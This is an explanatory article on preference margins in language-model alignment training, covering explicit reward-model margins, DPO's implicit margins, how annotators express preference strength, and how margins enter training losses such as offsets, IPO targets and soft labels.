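# Preference margins in alignment training: choosing and weighting pairs by explicit and implicit margins

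## What is a preference margin, and what makes it explicit or implicit?

A language model that has only learned to continue text does not reliably answer questions well or refuse dangerous requests, so developers train it further, in a stage called alignment training. Much of this training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses. A human annotator or another model marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. These labels record which response was preferred, but not by how much, so a pair with a correct answer and a harmful one gets the same labels as a pair of decent answers that the annotator could hardly tell apart.

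A preference margin is the amount by which the chosen response beats the rejected one. The margin is explicit when it comes from outside the model in training, either as an annotator's rating or as the difference between two scores from a reward model (a model that has learned from preferences to give any response a number). It is implicit when researchers compute it from the probabilities that a language model gives to the two responses. Researchers use both kinds to decide which pairs to train on and how much each should count. Papers often use "margin" for quantities that differ in source, scale and sign.

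### Reward models and the explicit margin

Nearly all of this work rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

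The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. After that the curve is nearly flat, so going from 5 to 10 raises the probability by less than one percentage point.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way to build a reward model on this assumption. Developers take a language model, add a linear layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one (winner and loser), the loss is

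$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

and the quantity inside $\sigma$ is the explicit margin:

$$m_{\text{explicit}} = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Adding the same amount to the rewards of both responses to a prompt doesn't change the predicted probability that one is preferred. A margin of 4.2 therefore has a fixed meaning that a single score of 4.2 lacks, at least for the reward model that produced it.

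### DPO and the implicit margin

In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is only a step on the way. Developers next train the policy, meaning the language model they want to improve, to earn high rewards without straying far from a frozen reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

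The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one and which is very expensive to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to express the reward through the policy:

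$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This cancellation lets developers using direct preference optimization (DPO) put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

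$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the implicit margin, which through the gradient of the loss also governs how hard each pair pulls on the policy. In other words:

$$m_{\text{implicit}} = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

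Here is the arithmetic for an example with β = 0.1. Each entry is a log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole response.

| Response | Policy | Reference policy | Policy minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −80 | −85 | +5 |
| Rejected | −95 | −90 | −5 |

The implicit margin is 0.1 × (5 − (−5)) = 1.0, and σ(1.0) gives a preference probability of about 0.73.

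The implicit margin measures how much the policy has changed the gap between the two responses' log-likelihoods, relative to the reference policy. The reference policy already gave the chosen response a log-likelihood 5 higher than the rejected one. The policy has widened that gap to 15, and only the extra 10 counts. If the reference policy had started with a gap of 20, the same policy would have an implicit margin of −0.5, even though it is still far more likely to write the chosen response. The margin can also be positive when the chosen response has become less likely. Policy log-likelihoods of −90 for the chosen response and −105 for the rejected one would still give a margin of 1.0, although both are lower than under the reference policy.

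### Equal at the optimum, different in practice

For a policy that has reached the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, the reward equation above holds exactly. Subtracting it for the two responses gives

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

so the explicit and implicit margins are the same number. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, treat this identity as the target that a policy in training should move towards. It also makes the role of β concrete. If a pair has an explicit margin of 1.0, the optimal policy must open a log-ratio gap of 10 when β is 0.1, but a gap of only 2 when β is 0.5.

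The two margins differ in practice because real policies are not at this optimum and real reward models are not the reward that generated the preferences. Some of the difference is only in units, since reward models have no common scale and papers disagree on whether to include β in the implicit margin. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) and *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) both leave it out, which gives the example above a margin of 10 instead of 1. Rho says that the two margins are proportional through β. Differences in units don't matter when one model ranks pairs against each other, but they do when someone sets a fixed threshold or subtracts an implicit margin from an explicit one.

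A difference in length can distort the implicit margin. A response's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), and so is its implicit reward (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*). Suppose that training has raised the log-likelihood of every token by 0.05. A 100-token response then gains 5 and a 400-token response gains 20, which at β = 0.1 creates a margin of 1.5 between two responses that differ only in length. A reward model computes its score from one final representation of the text, not by summing over tokens, so it avoids this effect, though it may have learned from its own training data to favor long answers.

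An implicit margin also depends on when training stops. It starts at zero and grows, so after the policy has seen a pair once or twice, it may still be well below the explicit margin. It can also overshoot. Rho repeats an argument by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that if every annotator of a pair prefers the same response, the observed preference rate is 100%, the Bradley–Terry model can match that rate only with an infinite margin, and DPO keeps pushing the log-ratios apart. Every pair with a single label meets this condition. Early stopping or some other restraint keeps the margins finite, so their size depends partly on training settings that have nothing to do with the preference. When Deng and colleagues weakened the restraint by lowering β to 0.01 and trained two 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 6,000 large-margin pairs, the models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic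 text, and their win rates fell by more than ten points.

Even with the same data, loss and starting model, explicit and implicit rewards generalize differently. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, note that DPO's implicit reward can approximate an explicit one in the limit, but conclude from their experiments that it generalizes only to a limited extent in practice. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 61,000 preference pairs. In the table below, accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. The margins are absolute values, which the researchers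 divided by the standard deviation of each model's rewards to remove the difference in scale.

| Test pairs | Accuracy, explicit | Accuracy, implicit | Margin, explicit | Margin, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback test set | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words. An update to an explicit reward model changes a new response's score according to how close that response's internal representation is to those of the chosen and rejected responses, and these representations largely encode meaning. An implicit reward changes token by token. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another that would have fitted in the same place, so the reward of a paraphrase may fall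 when it should rise. The derivation assumes that the representations stay fixed during training, but the experiments agreed with it even without this constraint. In the experiment with the starkest result, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. Both kinds scored 100% on the original sentences, but on paraphrases the explicit models still scored 100% and the implicit ones about 2%.

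A rival explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task, because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The same researchers tested this with a graph puzzle in which checking a solution is easy and finding one is hard. The implicit model distinguished right from wrong solutions 99.3% of the time but could not produce any correct ones, which contradicts the rival explanation on this puzzle. Explicit rewards are not always better, since the last row of the table shows the implicit models ahead on mathematics and code after training on general chat. When an implicit margin is used to select data, it partly measures how a response is worded.

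### Signed and absolute margins

The formulas above give signed margins. A signed margin is negative when the scorer (the reward model or the policy) gives the rejected response the higher reward, contradicting the label. An absolute margin is the distance between the two rewards, without the sign. Papers use both, often under the same name.

Which pairs count as small depends on whether the margin is signed or absolute. Suppose three pairs have signed margins of −3, 0.1 and 4. The scorer rates the rejected response well above the chosen one in the first pair, and rates the two responses almost equally in the second. The first pair has the smallest signed margin, but the second has the smallest absolute margin. Qi and colleagues rank by signed margin, so their smallest-margin subset starts with pairs whose scores contradict their labels. Huang and colleagues define both the explicit and the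 implicit margin as absolute values.

In one of their examples, a reward model scored the chosen response 6.2 higher than the rejected one, while the policy's implicit margin for the pair was −5.5. The rejected response was the correct answer, so the reward model had mislabelled the pair. The signed margins differ by 11.7, which suggests that the policy has a great deal to learn from the pair, but their absolute values differ by only 0.7, which makes the pair look unremarkable. Neither comparison identifies the labelling error, but using absolute values at least keeps the pair from ranking at the top. When the same reward model labels the pairs and supplies the explicit margins, those margins are all positive by construction, so their signed and absolute values are the same.

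### Getting an implicit margin before training

The model about to be trained with DPO (the target model) cannot rank its own training data by implicit margin. At the start of DPO, the policy and the reference policy are the same model, so every log-ratio is zero, and so is every implicit margin. Researchers therefore need another source for the margins, called a selector. They have found four ways around this problem.

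Deng and colleagues used a small model as a stand-in for the larger target models. They ran DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with 2,000 random pairs from each dataset, which is about 3% of UltraFeedback. They then scored every pair with the small model's likelihoods before and after training, and used the scores to choose data for target models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Another option is to use an existing aligned model together with the checkpoint from which its preference training began. Qi and colleagues did this with a public Llama 3 model and its supervised checkpoint, then trained quite different models on the selected pairs. The method requires no training of the selector, only four forward passes per pair (two models, two responses each). However, both checkpoints must be available, and any bias in the aligned model passes into the selected data.

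Researchers can also give the target itself a short warm-up with DPO and read the margins from the resulting checkpoint. In the nearest published case, *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and analysed the margins at checkpoints during training. They used the target's own margins because, by their estimates, a pair that helps one model can harm another. Scoring is quick once the checkpoint exists. A forward pass over the 5,000 pairs took one to three minutes on a single GPU. However, if a pair was in the warm-up set, its margin partly reflects the model's recent training on that pair.

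The last way does without a reference policy. SimPO (simple preference optimization) is a relative of DPO that defines the implicit reward, in the form that Huang and colleagues give, as

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, so the reward is β times the average log-likelihood per token. Its loss is DPO's with this reward in place of the log-ratio and a fixed margin offset, γ, subtracted inside $\sigma$. The SimPO margin is generally not zero before training, because it compares the two responses directly and not the policy with its own copy. It is also a different quantity, and it can point the other way. If the chosen response in the earlier example has 100 tokens and the rejected one 190, their averages under the policy are −0.8 and −0.5. DPO's implicit margin for that pair was +1.0. SimPO's is negative.

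### How far the margins agree

Explicit and implicit margins can rank the same pairs differently, so the choice between them matters. Deng and colleagues compared the two on UltraFeedback, using explicit margins from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and implicit margins from their small DPO-trained Llama, and found a weak correlation. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had a wide range of explicit margins, including strongly negative ones, and vice versa. However, implicit margins from a 1-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model correlated strongly with each other. Both patterns held on the other datasets in the study.

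The agreement between the two model sizes makes it plausible to select pairs with a small model in place of a larger one. But both models come from one family, so their agreement is weak evidence about selectors and targets from different families. It also does not refute Zhang and colleagues' claim that a pair's value depends on the model, since two models can give a pair the same margin and still gain different amounts from training on it.

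The weak correlation is harder to interpret because the Skywork model and the small Llama differ in size and training data as well as in how they compute a reward. The plot therefore can't show how much of their disagreement comes from the difference between explicit and implicit margins. It also doesn't show which scorer is right. Explicit margins can also disagree with each other. Deng and colleagues took freshly generated pairs to which one reward model gave the largest available margin, and a second reward model of similar measured quality scored many of them as ambiguous.

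### Datasets and tests

Most studies on margins use the same few datasets. UltraFeedback contains responses by several models to prompts from many sources. An automatic judge scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt form a pair. Some studies keep the prompts but replace the responses with samples from the target model, which makes the pairs on-policy. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts with human judgements of which summary is better. The version that Deng and colleagues used has about 93,000 training pairs. HH, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, contains dialogues in which people compared two assistant replies, and has about 86,000 training pairs.

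AlpacaEval 2 gives a model 805 questions and has a GPT-4 judge compare each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. It reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 difficult prompts from real users. RewardBench tests reward models rather than policies. It measures how often a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one in chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

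## How do annotators and reward models state the strength of a preference?

The most direct way to get an explicit margin is to ask annotators how much better the chosen response is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's language model, annotators rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. They used a five-point scale, with "much better" and "slightly better" on each side and "about the same" in the middle.

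Ratings order preferences by strength, but they don't define whether the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "significantly better". Developers who want a numerical margin therefore have to choose the numbers themselves.

Scoring each response separately avoids this choice, because the margin is the difference between the two scores. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, treat the score differences in UltraFeedback as the true strength of each preference. Many of these differences are small. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, made a cleaner version of the dataset by dropping every pair with a difference of 0.5 or less, which reduced the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400.

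When annotators score responses separately, their margins can differ because people use scales differently. One annotator may give two responses 9 and 6, a margin of 3, while another gives them 7 and 6, a margin of 1, even though they agree on which response is better and perhaps on how much better. Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier research that found this kind of inconsistency, and other work in which direct comparisons gave more reliable annotations than rating scales.

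### Votes, response times and reward models

If several people label the same pair, the share who choose the winner is another measure of strength. Run in reverse, the Bradley–Terry model converts a share $p$ into a distance between rewards:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 60% majority gives a margin of 0.41, a 90% majority gives 2.2, and unanimity gives an infinite margin. If each pair has only one label, a reward model's score difference can estimate how a vote would split.

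Annotators also reveal something about the strength of a preference without being asked. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) defines strength as the distance between two utilities, which here means rewards. This distance gives information that a plain label doesn't. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B must be better than C, even though nobody compared them. Asking annotators for the distance takes extra effort, and people may not be good at judging their own preferences. *ResponseRank* therefore uses signals such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger.

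Response times are noisy because annotators differ in speed and tasks differ in complexity. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within a group, such as the decisions of one annotator, and uses only their order. In simulations with known utilities, reward models trained this way matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as much data. A control with shuffled response times confirmed that the gain came from the times. But the simulated times were designed to depend on the utility differences, so the result shows that the method can use such a signal, not how strong the signal is in real annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues also report gains on language data, where they used agreement between annotators as the signal.

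Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure whether a model has learned distances, since a model can order every pair correctly and still get all the distances wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose also measuring the correlation between the true and predicted absolute differences in utility. This correlation is 1 when the predicted distances are proportional to the true ones and 0 when the model has learned nothing about them. Computing it exactly requires the true utilities, which real datasets generally lack.

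Reward models are the easiest source of margins because they can score any pair without new annotation. Some score each response separately, and the margin is the difference between the two scores. Others read both responses together and output one number for the comparison. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes both designs for a weak model that labels preferences. With separate scores, A's margin over C always equals A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. This is not guaranteed when a model reads the pair jointly, and swapping the two responses may not even reverse the sign of its output.

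### Size, confidence and agreement

The "strength" of a preference can mean how large the difference between two responses is, how sure an annotator feels of their choice, or how many annotators agree. Here is an invented example with ten annotators and three pairs.

- Two recipes are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake. All ten annotators prefer the correct one, and all think that the difference is trivial.
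- Two wedding toasts differ in style. Six people much prefer the funny one and four much prefer the solemn one. Everyone is sure of their own taste.
- Two answers recommend different doses of a drug, and one dose is dangerous. The annotators know that the difference matters enormously but not which answer is right. Six of them pick the safe one.

| Pair | Size of the difference | Confidence | Vote share | Bradley–Terry margin |
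|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Trivial | High | 100% | Infinite |
| Toasts | Large | High | 60% | 0.41 |
| Doses | Large | Low | 60% | 0.41 |

The recipes differ the least but have by far the largest Bradley–Terry margin. The model treats every comparison as equally noisy, so it can fit a unanimous vote only with a large margin. Two nearly identical responses, however, are very easy to compare, and a tiny difference can decide every vote. A trained reward model may reduce the problem because it scores all responses with one function. But if correctly spelled responses win almost every such comparison in its training data, it will also learn a large margin between them and the misspelled ones.

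The toasts and the doses get the same margin for different reasons. Annotators disagree about the toasts because they want different things, and about the doses because they don't know enough to identify the answer they all want. Annotators with more expertise would change the vote on the doses but leave the vote on the toasts about the same.

Rating scales can also mix confidence and size. The lowest rating in Llama 2, "negligibly better / unsure", would fit both the recipes and the doses. Confidence is more useful for finding wrong labels, and size is more useful for deciding which differences the model most needs to learn.

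### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues propose a way to learn margins without asking anyone for a number. They call it preferences over preferences (PoP), and it works like this:

1. An annotator sees two preference pairs, with the chosen and rejected responses marked. The pairs can have different prompts.
2. The annotator says which pair has the stronger preference.
3. If the answer is the pair in which A beat B, and not the one in which C beat D, it implies that $r(A) - r(B) > r(C) - r(D)$.
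4. During training, the model's current margin on the weaker pair becomes a margin offset for the stronger one. If the weaker pair has a margin of 0.8, the loss pushes the stronger pair's margin above 0.8.

The annotator's answers determine only the order of the margins, and their scale comes from the model's own rewards. The idea comes from MACBETH, a 1994 decision-analysis method that builds numerical scales from judgements about which differences are larger.

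A dataset of 60,000 pairs allows about 1.8 billion of these comparisons, but the researchers used only 120,000. They tried two ways of choosing them. In the random version, they drew two pairs at random and asked which was stronger. In the iterative version, they matched every pair with two weaker ones. Each comparison trains the model only on the stronger pair, so the random version rarely trains it on weak preferences.

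In the first set of experiments, the researchers computed the answers from UltraFeedback's scores. In the second, they had GPT-4.1-mini make the comparisons for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Win rates are against plain DPO, as judged by UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is how often the trained model's implicit rewards favor the preferred response in UltraFeedback test pairs.

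| Source of the comparisons and test | Plain DPO | Score differences as margins | PoP, random | PoP, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: win rate against plain DPO | – | 61.3% | 62.4% | 57.8% |
| Scores: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 11.7% | 12.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Scores: accuracy | 71.2% | 71.9% | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini: win rate against plain DPO | – | 56.9% | 62.2% | – |
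| GPT-4.1-mini: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 7.7% | 10.4% | 11.1% | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini: accuracy | 62.8% | 61.3% | 63.0% | – |

The iterative version is much better at classifying pairs but worse than the random version at writing responses. Chittepu and colleagues found that it gets more weak preferences right but fewer strong ones, and they suspect it overfits to noise in the weak ones.

The first three rows can't show that comparing preferences is a better way to annotate. The comparisons were computed from the same scores that the competing method used as margins, so they contained no extra information. Any advantage must come from how the training uses them, such as letting the model set its own scale or training more often on strong pairs. Extra training is a less likely explanation. PoP trains on twice as many examples, but a second pass through the full dataset lowered the score-difference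 method's win rate from 61.3% to 56.1%.

The GPT-4.1-mini experiment is a fairer test of the annotation itself. PoP's five-point lead in win rate there is well outside the reported error, but its lead on AlpacaEval 2 is not. The method also seems robust to realistic mistakes. With noise that made wrong answers more likely for preferences of similar strength, win rates stayed between 54% and 59% at every noise level, although the random version had reached 62.4% without added noise.

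No human annotators took part in these experiments. Chittepu and colleagues argue that the task is natural for people because it needs only one binary judgement, but making that judgement requires reading two prompts and four responses, then deciding, say, whether one poem beats another by more than one factual answer beats another. Their instructions to GPT-4.1-mini are also somewhat ambiguous about what strength means. They define a stronger preference as one with a large discrepancy, in which the chosen response is "clearly better", but "clearly" could mean either that the difference is large or that it is certain. The misspelled recipe could therefore count as either a strong or a weak preference.

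### Are slight preferences less reliable?

Reward models are less accurate on pairs where annotators have only a slight preference. The accuracy of the Llama 2 reward models is highest on pairs that annotators rated "significantly better" and falls steadily towards "negligibly better / unsure". This may be because the differences are too subtle for the reward model to detect, or because the labels are less consistent, in which case even a perfect reward model would often fail to match the labels.

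Repeating the annotation helps separate the two. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers.

| First judgement | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |

These figures suggest a rough ceiling on reward model accuracy. Suppose each judgement matches the person's stable preference with a fixed probability, and errors in the two sessions are independent. The repeat rates then imply that about 85% of the "much better" labels and 71% of the "slightly better" labels are right, and no reward model could reliably match a larger share. The real ceilings may be a little higher, because a change to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat the choice.

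The sample is so small that the 15-point gap could be due to chance. The pairs were also unusual, because an automatic judge had selected, for each person, the 15 out of 100 with the most substantial differences. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too inconsistent for their reward model and kept only 291 clear preferences from the 673 pairs in which people had preferred one response.

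A second scorer gives another check on labels. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public preference datasets with an independent 8-billion-parameter reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. It agreed more often on the fifth, a code dataset, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot. The disagreements don't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong, although a comparison with another reward model gave broadly similar results. They also have no simple relation to margin size. HelpSteer's score differences cluster much closer to zero than UltraFeedback's, but its agreement rate is in the same range.

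Xu and colleagues come closest to asking directly whether annotators mislabel weak preferences more often, but they assume a link instead of measuring it. In their model, annotators first choose according to their true preference, and outside factors such as distraction then flip some labels. The probability of a flip depends on response length, how predictable the wording is, and the size of the implicit margin. The researchers created most of their flipped labels artificially from these same features. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO fell from 68.2% to 51.9%.

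One of their experiments used UltraFeedback's labels without artificial flips. Correcting for estimated flips raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, which would make sense if some of the original labels were wrong. The win rate hardly changed, though, and the accuracy gain doesn't show how much the margin contributed compared with length and wording.

Some of the unreliability would remain even if every annotator paid full attention. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the lower-reward response 45% of the time when the true margin is 0.2 and 5% of the time when it is 3. A dataset with one label per pair will therefore contain many more reversed labels among its weak preferences.

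## How does a margin enter the training loss?

DPO already weights pairs by their implicit margin, even if nobody adds a second margin to the loss. Let Δ be a pair's implicit margin, with β included. The loss for the pair is −log σ(Δ), and its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the chosen response's likelihood and lowers the rejected one's. The gradient weight σ(−Δ) scales the update. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives that every pair starts training with Δ = 0 and a gradient weight of 0.5, and that the weight falls as the margin grows. It is 0.12 at Δ = 2 and 0.88 at Δ = −2. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight, which some researchers give as a reason for selecting hard pairs.

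β appears in this gradient twice, once inside Δ and once in front. *LSC-DPO* (2026) calls this a coupling between β and the evolving margin. When the log-ratio gap is 0, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the push from 0.05 to 0.005. When the gap has reached 50, the same change raises the push from 0.0007 to 0.004. A low β thus makes DPO start more gently and stop later.

The gradient weight depends only on the policy's likelihoods, not on how strong the preference is. A pair that differs by one spelling mistake starts with the same weight of 0.5 as a pair in which one answer recommends a dangerous dose. To account for the strength of the preference, developers introduce another margin, *m*, from ratings or a reward model. They can subtract it from Δ as an offset, make it the target for Δ, or multiply the loss by it. The table shows how strongly one pair pushes on Δ in each case when *m* is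 3.

| Current margin Δ | Plain loss | Offset of 3 | Weight of 3 | Squared error with target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 | −2 |

The offset and the weight have almost the same effect at Δ = 1, but at Δ = 4 the pair still gets a substantial gradient with the offset and very little with the weight. On a badly misranked pair, the weight triples the gradient, while the offset adds almost nothing because its gradient weight can't exceed 1. The last column has its own scale, so only its pattern matters. It is the only column that turns negative, which means training reduces a margin that has become too large.

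### Offsets

Meta's Llama 2 team used an offset for its reward models in 2023:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team tried offsets of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four ratings, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Chittepu and colleagues report that the offset could make the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses were easier to separate.

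An offset shifts the whole loss curve along the Δ axis. With an offset of 3, a pair at Δ = 3 has the same gradient weight as a pair at Δ = 0 without an offset. Training may end with a pair still below the offset, so the offset is not a strict minimum, and training on a pair continues after it passes the offset.

With an offset in the loss, the model's margins also no longer estimate how people would vote. Suppose many people vote on one pair and 75% prefer the same response. The plain loss is lowest at Δ = 1.1, which the Bradley–Terry model converts back into 75%. If every vote carries an offset of 3, the loss is lowest at about Δ = 3.7, which converts to 98%. This does no harm if developers only need the ranking.

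In 2024, Afra Amini and colleagues applied the idea to policies in DPO with an offset (ODPO), where a reward model both labels the pairs and supplies the offsets. SimPO, from the same year, subtracts the same constant, γ, from every pair's reward difference, so its margin doesn't reflect how strong each preference is. When Chittepu and colleagues added an offset of 1 to every pair in DPO, their 3-billion-parameter model won 54.9% of comparisons against plain DPO, with no change in accuracy or in its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. With offsets equal to UltraFeedback's score differences, the model won 61.3%. This suggests that the variation between pairs matters, although the two sets of offsets may also differ in average size.

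In DPO, the reference policy's log-likelihood gap between the two responses already acts as a hidden offset on the policy's gap. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that this offset is negative when the reference policy favors the rejected response. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected response a log-likelihood 20 higher than the chosen one, and training narrows the gap to 5. At β = 0.1, Δ is 1.5 and the gradient weight has dropped to 0.18, but the policy is still more likely to write the rejected response. The paper describes two losses, CPO and E-CPOC, whose offsets cannot be negative.

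Another loss from 2024, α-DPO, replaces SimPO's constant offset with one that varies from pair to pair. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) explains that α-DPO sets this offset by interpolating between the behavior of the policy and that of the reference policy. The offset therefore reflects what the models already do rather than how much anyone prefers the chosen response.

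### Targets

An offset, like the plain loss, lets the margin of a singly labelled pair grow without limit. Azar and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 with identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. Writing $h$ for the log-ratio gap, so that Δ = β$h$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

This loss is lowest at Δ = 0.5 for every pair. At β = 0.1, that is a log-ratio gap of 5, so training reduces a gap of 8 toward 5. Rho notes that this fixed target amplifies preferences whose true margin is below 0.5 and dampens those above it. The method keeps margins from growing without limit, but it also trains the policy to put the same gap between the two recipes as between the two doses.

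Lowering β makes the first updates larger in IPO and smaller in DPO. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives IPO's gradient at a gap of zero as −1/β, so reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the initial gradient ten times larger, while the same change would make DPO's ten times smaller. A developer who switches from one loss to the other but keeps the same β and learning rate therefore changes the size of the first updates as well as the shape of the loss.

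A target can also differ from pair to pair. At DPO's optimum, the implicit and explicit margins are equal, so an obvious choice is to fit the policy's margin directly to the reward model's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\Delta - m_{\text{explicit}}\big)^2$$

Huang and colleagues contrast this kind of regression with DPO and SimPO, which only push the margin up. In the usual offline datasets, the response with the higher reward-model score is always labelled as preferred, so no reversed labels pull a margin back towards its true size. A regression target does pull it back, but it also makes the policy match the reward model's scale, including any errors in it.

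Soft labels also set a target margin, but they express it as a probability. The loss treats a "slightly better" pair as if, for example, 75% of annotators had preferred the chosen response, and adds a small loss term for the opposite label. This puts the minimum at Δ = ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.1. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example probabilities, which correspond to target margins of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. Unlike with a squared error, the gradient with respect to Δ never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

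Afsharrad and colleagues avoid choosing numbers for the ratings by learning them with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Each rating corresponds to a range of margins, and the model learns the thresholds between the ranges together with the rewards. If the range for rating $z$ runs from $\zeta_z$ to $\zeta_{z+1}$, the probability of that rating is

$$P(z) = \sigma(\zeta_{z+1} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_z - \Delta)$$

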